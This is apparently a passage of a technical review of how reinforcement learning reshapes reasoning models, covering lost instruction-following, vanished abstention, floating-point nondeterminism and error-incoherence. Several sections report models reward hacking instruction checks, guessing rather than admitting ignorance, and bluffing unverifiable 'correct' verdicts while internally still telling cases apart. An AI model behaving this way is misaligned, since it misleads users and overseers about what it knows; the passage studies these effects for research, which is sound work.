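The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, which the theorem doesn't predict. For an ideal policy, a reward that applies only under the Nerdy prompt affects only the replies to that prompt. Nerdy replies were 2.5% of ChatGPT's output and contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so the habit was concentrated there. But OpenAI found that, over training, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

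## What happens to behaviour the reward does not score?

The goblin habit spread into conversations where no reward had favoured it. Training can also weaken a model's useful behaviour, such as keeping to a word limit or admitting that it can't answer a question. If the reward covers only the final answer, the decline won't show up in the reward curve.

In the recipe example, the verifier gave full marks for "750" whether or not the reply kept to one sentence, so training gave the model no reason to keep obeying the cook. Xu describes such a reward as incomplete. The true reward has two parts,

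$$R_{\text{true}} = R_{\text{train}} + R_{\text{missing}}$$

and training optimizes only the first. Suppose that keeping to one sentence is worth another 0.5 to the cook. A model that always answers correctly but keeps to one sentence in only 40% of its replies earns the maximum training reward of 1. Its true reward averages 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2, when it could have been 1.5 at no cost in training reward. Xu proves a general version. A policy that is optimal for the training reward falls short of the best true reward if, at some point it reaches, another choice is just as good for the training reward and would collect more of the missing part than the policy does on average.

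The proof shows that there is a shortfall, but not that training makes it worse. A model that followed a one-sentence limit 95% of the time would also fall short, and this reward would neither raise nor lower that rate. Obedience declines only if something in training works against it. Following the instruction may make a problem harder, so that replies that ignore it are correct more often and receive more reward. Or training on ordinary problems may strengthen general habits, such as writing long worked solutions, that carry over when the user asks for something else.

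### Correct answers, ignored instructions

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a benchmark that measures how well models obey instructions while solving mathematics problems. Each of its 420 prompts combines a problem with one, two or three instructions that a short program can check. The 15 basic instructions cover length, language and keywords, format, and fixed openings or endings. For example, a prompt may ask for an answer in Chinese, without commas, or in exactly three bullet points. A reply counts as fully obedient only if it follows every instruction in the prompt.

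The best of the 23 reasoning models tested, Qwen3-14B, followed all the instructions in only 50.7% of the prompts. Adding the instructions made 21 of the 23 models less accurate, with Qwen3-14B falling from 71.4% to 64.3%, so following them probably makes the problems harder.

Fu and colleagues trained four base models on about 40,000 mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, which here meant training to imitate 18,000 correct worked solutions from a larger reasoning model. The correctness figures below are averages over five mathematics tests, and all figures are percentages.

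| Base model | Correct, before and after RL | Fully obedient, before and after RL | Fully obedient after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.21 → 14.58 | 10.00 → 9.52 | 7.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.59 → 28.39 | 15.95 → 10.48 | 7.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.91 → 24.88 | 9.28 → 8.33 | 7.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.68 → 32.61 | 9.76 → 7.85 | 8.09 |

After reinforcement learning, all four models followed every instruction on fewer of the 420 prompts. The number fell by 23 for Qwen2.5-7B and by 2, 4 and 8 for the others. Only the Qwen2.5-7B drop is clearly larger than expected by chance. The other three models could not get much worse, since before training they already failed to follow at least one instruction in about nine prompts out of ten.

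Xu cites these results as direct support for the incomplete-reward argument. They are consistent with it, but the training set consisted of competition problems, not requests about commas or bullet points. If no training prompt contained such a request, the model had no such instruction to follow or ignore during training, and the decline must have come from habits that carried over from the competition problems.

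Another experiment by Fu and colleagues suggests the same thing. They gave a small reasoning model further reinforcement learning with different limits on reply length. Replies over the limit earned no reward, but the reward still did not score whether the model followed instructions. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, full obedience rose from 17.1% to 19.1%, while accuracy fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. With a limit of about 8,000, obedience fell to 14.3% and accuracy rose to 39.8%. These differences are again small, and the two intermediate limits gave nearly identical obedience. Still, obedience rose with one limit and fell with another when neither reward scored it, so the missing reward can't be the whole explanation.

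Fu and colleagues suspect that a long reasoning trace puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. When they repeated the instruction at the end of the trace, the share of responses in which Qwen3-32B followed every instruction rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, though its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The model could evidently still follow many of the instructions it had failed to follow before.

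Their claim that models sacrifice one goal for the other is weaker. In the four models they analysed, fewer replies were both correct and obedient than were only one of the two, but this can happen even when the goals don't conflict. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, was correct on 32% of the prompts and obedient on 28%. If correctness and obedience were unrelated, 9% of its replies would be both, 23% only correct and 19% only obedient. The share of replies that are both still matters most to users, and *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) makes it the central question for training on a single verifier.

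### Small averages and many reversals

Reasoning can change which instructions a model obeys even if the number it obeys hardly changes. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) tested five Qwen3 models on the 541 prompts of IFEval with their reasoning mode on and then off. The weights and prompts were the same, so the comparison separates the effect of writing a reasoning trace from the effect of training.

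With reasoning on, the share of prompts that passed fell by between 0.55 and 3.52 percentage points, yet between 10% and 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse. For Qwen3-14B, about 26 prompts newly passed and 29 newly failed, a net loss of 3. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that reasoning made no difference and miss the instructions that newly failed.

The reversals follow a pattern. Reasoning raised scores by an average of 5.3 points on instructions that require counting or coordinating parts of a reply, but lowered them by 8.5 points on instructions about exact local form, where one stray character is enough to fail. The same pattern held in all four models of another family, Hunyuan, with gains of 10.6 to 20.1 points in the first group and losses of 5.3 to 9.6 in the second. This second result matters because Senthil Kumar grouped the instructions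 after seeing the Qwen3 results, which would normally be a reason to doubt the pattern. Three of the Hunyuan models improved overall with reasoning on, and the fourth showed no overall change.

Much of the loss on exact form comes from longer answers, which have more room for mistakes. When Senthil Kumar compared only answers of similar length, the loss shrank to about 2 points. Discussing the instruction in the trace didn't help much either. For the counting and coordinating group, an automatic measure of the trace's relevance to the instruction had almost no correlation with whether the final answer complied.

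Some of the reversals may have nothing to do with reasoning, because any change to the wording of a reply can reverse a borderline result. Comparing two sampled runs in the same mode would show how many reversals occur without a change of mode. Random reversals are a less likely explanation for the difference between the two groups of instructions, since they would affect both groups similarly.

### Do current frontier models still lose obedience?

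The MathIF models all date from 2025 or earlier and have at most 70 billion parameters. The evidence for the strongest models of late 2026 is indirect, partly because their developers rarely release the checkpoints needed for a before-and-after comparison. In Google's test of easy questions, Gemini 4 Carbon did far better on mathematical and rule-following questions with more reasoning effort. Reasoning therefore doesn't have to conflict with following rules in a current model, at least on short tasks.

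However, high scores on checkable instructions can mislead. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, show that frontier models can get full credit for replies with little substantive content. They also found that publicly released models satisfied more constraints after reinforcement learning with instruction checks as the reward, but gave lower-quality replies. This is the reverse of the problem in MathIF, because here the reward covers the constraint but not the answer's content. In general, a weak grader can teach a model to exploit the check instead of doing the task.

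*Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models keep reasoning when told not to. It compares six settings, from an explicit invitation to think step by step to a reply that already begins with "The answer is". A reward for correct answers would tend to encourage this unwanted reasoning whenever it helps the model answer correctly.

The loss in MathIF probably depends on the training recipe and is not an inevitable result of reasoning. Ren and colleagues, for instance, raised a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's IFEval score from 61.7 to 71.7 by including obedience in the reward, while its average on reasoning tests stayed at 52.0.

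### Why "I don't know" disappears

A reward that ignores the one-sentence limit neither encourages nor discourages following it, but a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else discourages "I don't know". If a model has probability p of answering correctly, its average reward is p for answering and 0 for abstaining. Guessing therefore gets a higher average reward whenever p is above zero, even if p is only 0.01.

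GRPO can train a model to guess rather than abstain. If seven rollouts in a group of eight answer "I don't know" and one guesses correctly, the guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and each abstention gets −0.38. If the guess is wrong, every reward is zero and nothing changes. An abstention can never get a positive advantage under this reward, because no rollout in the group can score lower.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs λ, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which beats abstaining only when

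$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with λ = 3, more than 75%. The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out this kind of rule in 1970 for classifiers that can decline to classify.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured what happens without such a penalty. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition problems, using PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. The prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but every problem in the standard training set was answerable, so that reply never received a reward. They then tested the models on questions with no determinate answer.

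In one test problem, a blackboard has consecutive whole numbers on it. Somebody erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. In the original problem the numbers start at 1, which makes the erased number 7. Shi and colleagues removed that condition, so the problem no longer had a single answer. A model with the standard training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Its arithmetic was correct, but nothing in the problem supported the assumption.

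Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of 600 unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models declined at most 1% after training. Refusals also became rare on factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?", although training had involved only mathematics. The models did not refuse especially often even before training. The test also counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the answer box, so a model that pointed out the missing condition in other words would have got no credit.

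The loss of refusals was easy to reverse. When Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded refusals on those, the refusal rate rose from 8% to 85%, while accuracy on school mathematics fell from 90% to 85%. The modified version used the same reinforcement learning method, so the standard reward probably caused the original loss. That reward may also partly explain why the reasoning models tested by Tu and colleagues left so few factual questions unanswered.

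### Rewards for claims that nobody can check

Sometimes a verifier can check one possible answer but not the other. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give the example of a model that must decide whether a Python function is correct. If the model answers "buggy" and supplies an input on which the function fails, a program can confirm the failure. No set of tests can fully confirm the answer "correct", so a reward based on tests also rewards that answer whenever the tests miss a bug. Bottman and Oblomkov call answering "correct" in that case a bluff.

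Suppose the reward pays b for an unchecked "correct" and r for a counterexample that works, and that the model's counterexamples work with probability p. On a buggy program, the bluff always earns b and an honest attempt earns pr on average. Training should therefore favour honesty if

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

and bluffing if the ratio is below 1. One 3-billion-parameter programming model produced working counterexamples 73.5% of the time. With b = r = 1, a group of four bluffs and four attempts has an average reward of about 0.87, so bluffs get an advantage of +0.13 and attempts average −0.13. Training would make this model bluff more, even though it can usually find the bug. A working counterexample would have to pay at least 1.36 times as much as the unchecked claim to reverse this.

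Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on two programming models, on logic puzzles and on school mathematics. In none of the runs with a ratio above 1 did honesty end in collapse, which they define as honest verdicts on at most 20% of the relevant cases. (They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would move the threshold.)

Just below the threshold, the outcome depended on how fast the model improved. In four logic-puzzle runs with a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell, then recovered to between 68% and 85%, because training made the honest attempts succeed more often. Control runs rewarded attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start but no extra reward for improvement, and all of them collapsed. At a ratio of 0.80, the model collapsed even with the real checker, because honest attempts became rare before they had improved enough.

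Increasing the reward for honest verdicts helps only up to a point. At a ratio of 3, the two programming models learned to call good programs buggy, and recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. Penalties for wrong answers can also be too large. By the rule, a penalty above about 2.3 should have favoured abstaining in the school mathematics runs. The model kept answering with a penalty of about 3, but with a penalty of about 9 it ended up answering at most 3% of the problems.

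The models that learned to bluff on the logic puzzles kept the information they needed to answer honestly. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. After honesty collapsed, the same classifier still ranked pairs of puzzles correctly 92% to 99% of the time. This is good evidence that training changed what the model reported more than what it could distinguish. But the experiments used models of at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the conditions near the threshold had only one training run.

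### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), however, found in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* that reinforcement learning on mathematics left general abilities intact. They trained versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of mathematics problems. One version learned by GRPO with a reward for correct answers. Two others learned by supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's correct solutions, one with the larger model's reasoning traces and one without.

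| Test | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, with traces | Imitation, without traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented content) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

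Reinforcement learning matched or beat imitation on mathematics and kept the base model's IFEval score, while imitation lowered that score by about 27 points. Scores of 2% or 3% on HaluEval probably mean that the grader often couldn't find an answer in the expected form, so the table may exaggerate how much ability the model lost through imitation. Still, a model that no longer answers in the expected form is less dependable. Huan and colleagues also found that the reinforcement-trained model's token probabilities stayed closer to the base model's than the imitation-trained model's did, which is expected because reinforcement learning can reinforce only replies the model already produces.

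MathIF's results support this comparison more than its headline suggests. Imitation lowered full obedience more than reinforcement learning did in three of the four models, and the difference in the fourth was a single prompt. The two studies differ only on whether reinforcement learning lowers obedience compared with the base model.

Both results can be true because the benchmarks test instruction-following in different settings. IFEval mostly asks for ordinary writing, where habits learned from mathematics are unlikely to appear. MathIF adds instructions to mathematics problems, for which the model has just learned to write long solutions. Huan and colleagues also used a larger and newer base model. Senthil Kumar's reversals show that a model can keep almost the same IFEval score without obeying the same instructions as before.

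Reinforcement learning seems to disturb unrelated behaviour very little, but it can quickly remove a behaviour that always earns zero, which is consistent with the loss of abstention. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognize invented content, and a model can get better at that while learning from its reward never to leave a question blank. Following MathIF's instructions falls somewhere between unrelated behaviour and behaviour that always earns zero. Running MathIF on Huan and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter models would show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the test and how much from the model.

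## Does longer reasoning make results less repeatable?

Long reasoning traces put more text between an instruction and the answer, and they also give two runs of the same prompt more places to diverge. A 10,000-token trace involves 10,000 successive token choices, each dependent on all the earlier ones.

Two runs can produce different text and still reach the same answer. For example, two runs of the pancake question could have almost no sentences in common and both end at 750 grams. Some studies measure whether the text repeats and others measure whether the answer does, and answers repeat far more often.

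### How an early difference grows

Two runs can diverge only at a step where more than one token has a realistic chance of being chosen. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two runs that should have been identical. In one run, the model's next token was "know", with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". In the other, tiny calculation errors had put "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. After that, the two runs were continuing different text, so their probabilities would have differed even with exact arithmetic.

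A longer trace contains more near-ties like this, so two runs are more likely to diverge even if each choice is just as stable. If one token in 5,000 changes between runs, the chance that two runs are still identical after n tokens is (1 − 1/5000)ⁿ, which is 90% after 500 tokens and 14% after 10,000. Near-ties may also be more frequent in reasoning models, since Yuan and colleagues found that the gap between these models' two most probable tokens was often very small.

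### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same output

Rounding can make a model's choice of tokens vary even at temperature zero, which ought to remove all randomness from that choice. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. BF16, a 16-bit number format that many developers use for language models, stores so few digits that the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. Suppose a computer adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. If it adds the two small numbers first, their sum of 0.0043 is just large enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 and 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 still leaves 1. The 32-bit format FP32 gives the same total in both orders.

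Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to parallel threads on the graphics processor (GPU). *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, disputes this. It shows that a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time. The article instead attributes the variation to changes in the size of the *batch*, the group of users' requests that a server processes together. The software splits up its sums differently for large and small batches, so a user's reply can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. This explanation also fits the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, who deliberately changed the batch size and the hardware.

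Thinking Machines gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with no reasoning trace. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, so this first difference did not affect accuracy.

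When the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 replies were identical. The rewritten version was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short replies in a separate test with a smaller model.

### How far the results spread

Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero under 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. The last column gives the typical standard deviation of a reply's length, in tokens.

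| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 | Length on AIME, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 119 |

A standard deviation of 9.15 points is large. If a model had a 50% chance of answering each of the 30 AIME questions correctly, independently in every run, its accuracy would have a standard deviation of 9.1 points. Twelve runs give only a rough estimate, so the true figure may well be lower, but changing the hardware seems to have changed accuracy nearly as much as drawing a fresh sample would.

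The AIME column makes the comparison between reasoning models and the others look clearer than it is, because a model that fails most AIME questions in every configuration has little accuracy to vary. On MATH500, which is easier, the reasoning models' accuracy varied only slightly more than the others'. The difference in length is much larger, though Yuan and colleagues allowed the reasoning models 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048. Both reasoning models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces, so the table is evidence about long reasoning and not directly about reinforcement learning.

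On MATH500, over 90% of the first model's replies diverged somewhere in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Most of those differences didn't affect whether the answer was right, but many did. The standard deviation in accuracy was still only 1.04 points because the gains and losses mostly cancel in the average. If the questions vary independently, that figure implies that the answers from any two configurations differ in correctness on roughly 11% of the 500 questions.

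In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared models' replies in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16, on the same hardware. Across six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, the wording of between 49% and 100% of replies differed between the formats. How much this affected correctness appeared to depend on the task. With Qwen2.5-3B, 19% of answers on GSM8K changed from right to wrong or the reverse. On the programming test HumanEval, the same model wrote identical text for only 26.2% of tasks, but its programs had the same pass-or-fail outcome on 97.6%.

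Near-ties between the top two logits accounted for almost all the forks examined. In a test with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, 59 of 100 replies diverged. The median gap at the fork was about 0.00001, and in 30 of the 59 cases BF16 had rounded the two logits to the same value. In replies that stayed identical, the median gap at matched positions was 5.9.

This suggests a repair that takes less computation than running the whole model in FP32. Du and colleagues recalculated only the last layer in FP32, and only when the top two tokens were nearly tied, which happened at about 1% of steps. On one type of GPU, the share of identical replies rose by 22 to 36 percentage points, and generation time rose by less than 4%. The benefit disappeared once the server handled eight or more requests together. Yuan and colleagues' repair, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits but does every calculation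 in 32. It kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32.

Exact calculation makes a model's answers repeatable, which helps with auditing and debugging, but it doesn't make them more likely to be right. At normal temperatures, rounding probably matters very little. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each AIME question, the first model's average accuracy varied between configurations by 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 answers, it varied by 0.4 points in BF16 and 0.7 in FP32. Random sampling alone could produce differences of this size.

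Rounding can also disturb reinforcement learning. The program that generates the rollouts and the program that updates the model often calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, so the training data come from a slightly different policy from the one being trained. In a Thinking Machines experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, the reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for this mismatch. Training went smoothly when the mismatch was corrected for or when both programs calculated exactly the same probabilities.

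### Consistent errors and scattered errors

Sampling at normal temperatures varies a model's answers more than rounding does, and Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how much of a model's error comes from such variation. They wanted to know whether advanced AI systems are likely to fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically, like a "hot mess". They split the error on each question into two parts, the squared bias and the variance. Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. If the right option is B, a model that picks C in all 30 runs has only bias, whereas one that picks a different letter each time has a good deal of variance. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

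$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \left(\text{bias}_i^2 + \text{variance}_i\right)}$$

where i runs over the questions. A score of 0 means that the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means that its average answer is right and all its errors are scatter. Despite the name, the score depends only on the outcomes, so a trace can be perfectly clear and still contribute to incoherence.

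Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks included two multiple-choice tests (GPQA for science and MMLU for general knowledge), 500 software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 samples per question, enough for their overall estimates to stabilize. On GPQA, the 30 samples came from ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three samples per set, so the GPQA score reflects variation between prompts as well as between reruns.

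They then sorted the questions by average trace length, or by number of actions for the software repairs, and divided them into groups of equal size. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer traces. In the Qwen3 family, the increase was almost the same for every model size, even though the larger models were more accurate.

### Why the score can rise when a model improves

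A pass-or-fail task shows what the score measures. Suppose a model passes with probability p, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The target is 1 and the average result is p, so the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Together they make up the failure rate, 1 − p, and the variance share is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{(1-p)^2 + p(1-p)} = p$$

For a single task, then, error-incoherence is simply the success rate. Hägele and colleagues used this squared-error version for the unit tests in SWE-bench. For multiple-choice questions, their main version compares probabilities by KL divergence. The last column of the table applies that version to a model that gives a single letter and wavers between the right letter and one wrong one:

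| Success rate | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Variance share | Share, KL version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 1.00 |

A model whose chance of answering correctly rises from 0.1 to 0.9 becomes nine times as "incoherent" on the squared-error version, although it fails far less often and its variance is the same. The KL version rises even faster because its average answer consists almost entirely of the most common letter, so once that letter is correct, almost all the remaining error counts as variance.

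Over many pass-or-fail tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a pass if the model tried again. This makes it useful for judging whether a retry is likely to help. Outcome consistency, by contrast, also counts the tasks a model always solves. But error-incoherence doesn't measure how often the model fails or how much damage it does. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection using the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The model would score as highly incoherent, and the post questions why that should reassure anyone about its goals. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's senior authors, replied that such a model would put us in a much better position. He has a point about that example, but the reassurance comes from the tiny bias, and the incoherence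 score adds nothing to it.

The arithmetic does not explain the main result, because accuracy was generally lower on questions with longer traces. If every question in a group had the same success rate, error-incoherence would have fallen. It could rise only because success rates differ within a group. For example, suppose a model always gets nine of ten quick questions right and always gets the tenth wrong. Its accuracy is 90% and its error-incoherence is 0. If it gets each of ten slow questions right half the time, its accuracy is 50% and its error-incoherence is 0.5. Another attempt is therefore more likely to correct a mistake made after a long trace than one made after a short trace. One possible exception is o3-mini on SWE-bench. Its incoherence rose most steeply with the number of actions, but the share of tasks it solved rose too, so part of the increase may be arithmetic.

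The way incoherence is calculated is a bigger problem for the paper's claims about model size. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy MMLU questions, but tended to be at least as incoherent on the hardest ones. Accuracy also improved fastest on the hardest questions. When a model goes from rarely solving a question to sometimes solving it, the share of its error that comes from variance rises, so it counts as more incoherent even though most users would consider the change an improvement.

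### Long and short attempts at the same question

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that sorting questions by trace length also sorts them by difficulty. Harder questions could produce both longer traces and less consistent answers, even if length itself did not reduce consistency. The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiment's results therefore fit more than one explanation.

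The paper's best evidence comes from comparing attempts at the same question. Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each GPQA question at that question's median length, and the attempts at each SWE-bench task at that task's median number of actions. Average accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain this, because both halves contain the same questions.

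Although average accuracy is similar in both halves, success rates on individual questions must differ. If every pass-or-fail test had the same success rate in both halves, error-incoherence would also be the same. For example, with two tests, short attempts might always pass one and always fail the other, while long attempts pass each half the time. Both halves have an accuracy of 50%, but error-incoherence is 0 for the short attempts and 0.5 for the long ones. Longer reasoning would then have made the model less reliable on the first test but allowed it to sometimes pass the second.

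It's unclear whether longer reasoning causes results to vary, because nobody assigned the attempts to be long or short. A model that makes a doubtful step early on may keep checking and restarting, and its uncertainty would explain both the long trace and the unpredictable answer. On GPQA, some of the ten sets of worked examples may also have encouraged both longer traces and different answers. The researchers say they did not test mechanisms. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another response on LessWrong, argues that the score combines at least three mechanisms that need different fixes.

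In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues changed reasoning length directly by giving the models larger reasoning budgets on GPQA. Accuracy rose, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning alone made answers less consistent, larger budgets should have raised incoherence. By the arithmetic above, the rise in accuracy would also tend to raise it, so even a slight fall is informative. Hägele and colleagues think that larger budgets help models notice and correct errors, but they found no clear support for this in the traces. The frequency of "Wait" in Qwen3's traces, a rough sign of self-correction, had no clear relation to incoherence on GPQA and was associated with higher incoherence on MMLU.

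Averaging over several attempts had a much larger effect. The experiment used 320 samples per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged the stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, and bias stayed the same. For example, a hypothetical squared bias of 0.04 and variance of 0.16 give an error-incoherence of 0.8. Averaging 16 attempts reduces the variance to 0.01 and the error-incoherence to 0.2, although each trace is as long as before. Any set of independent samples would behave this way, so the result doesn't explain why answers from single long traces vary, but it does show that more reasoning in total can make the outcome steadier. Averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

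The paper also reports rising incoherence in small networks trained to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Each predicted step is the starting point for the next, so errors can build up. This is one way longer reasoning could make results less repeatable. However, the networks always chose their most probable token, and the variance came from different starting positions, so the experiment provides little evidence about reruns of the same task.

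### When longer traces lower accuracy

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, came closer to testing length directly. They trained three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters by reinforcement learning and varied how strongly training favored short replies, while keeping the data and number of training steps the same for each model and type of task. The resulting policies differed in average reply length by design.

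In many settings, accuracy rose with reply length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per reply, while the version trained without a length penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. The pattern also appeared on two programming tests. It was weaker for Qwen3-1.7B, whose version without a penalty matched or slightly outperformed the best penalized one.

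To find out why, Nohara and colleagues looked at the most common answer to each problem. *Mode accuracy* is the share of problems for which that answer is right, and *mode leakage* is the average share of samples that give some other answer. Mode accuracy kept rising with trace length even where ordinary accuracy had stopped rising. Suppose a model with short traces has the right most common answer on 70% of problems and gives its most common answer in 90% of samples. Ignoring correct answers outside the mode, its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%. If longer traces raise mode accuracy to 80% but only 75% of samples now give the most common answer, accuracy falls to 60% because the model's answers vary more.

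This is the best evidence that long reasoning can reduce rerun stability, but the effect depends on length. In three of the four settings shown in detail, mode leakage was high for short replies, lowest at a moderate length and higher again for long replies. Very short replies scattered because the model had not settled on any answer. Leakage rose across the whole range of lengths only in Qwen3-4B-Base. The penalty may also have changed more than length, for example by favoring particular methods, so even this experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of tokens.

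### Shorter traces and sensitivity to temperature

Reinforcement learning can itself lengthen traces, and Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is partly a side effect of how it penalizes failure. When the algorithm PPO penalizes a wrong answer, it averages the loss over the T tokens of the reply. With a common setting called λ, which controls how far back along the reply the final reward reaches, the average loss is roughly proportional to

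$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

where R is the reward minus what the model expected. For a wrong answer R is negative, so a reply ten times as long has a tenth of the average loss. For a right answer the sign reverses, and the formula favors short replies. When Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four problems that it always failed, its replies grew longer as the loss fell. That correlation alone can't prove the explanation, because the formula makes the loss of a long wrong reply smaller whatever caused its length.

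Their remedy was a second round of PPO on only eight problems that the model could sometimes solve. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a smaller model from the same family as the one with the 9.15-point spread. Over four benchmarks, its average reply shrank from 6,848 tokens to 3,119, while average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. Accuracy fell by between 1.2 and 3.2 points on the three mathematics tests, but a large gain on science and engineering questions raised the average.

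The shorter-winded model was also less sensitive to temperature:

| Model | MATH500, temperature 0.6 | MATH500, temperature 0 | AIME 2024, temperature 0.6 | AIME 2024, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second round | 84.3% | 70% | 32.5% | 13.3% |
| After the second round | 81% | 81% | 30% | 23.3% |

Before the extra training, the model did much worse when it always picked the most probable token (temperature 0). One likely reason is that reasoning models can get stuck in endless repetition, and a little randomness helps them escape. After the training, temperature made no difference on MATH500. The training both shortened the traces and changed the policy's probabilities, so it's impossible to tell which change made the model less sensitive to temperature.

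The improvement on MATH500 is stronger evidence than the improvement on AIME. Fatemi and colleagues ran each model once at temperature zero. The 11-point improvement on MATH500 is far larger than the spread of about 1 point that Yuan and colleagues measured on the same test for the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family. The 10-point improvement on AIME is a difference of three questions, which a different GPU or batch size might have produced.

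## Do answers hold up when the prompt changes?

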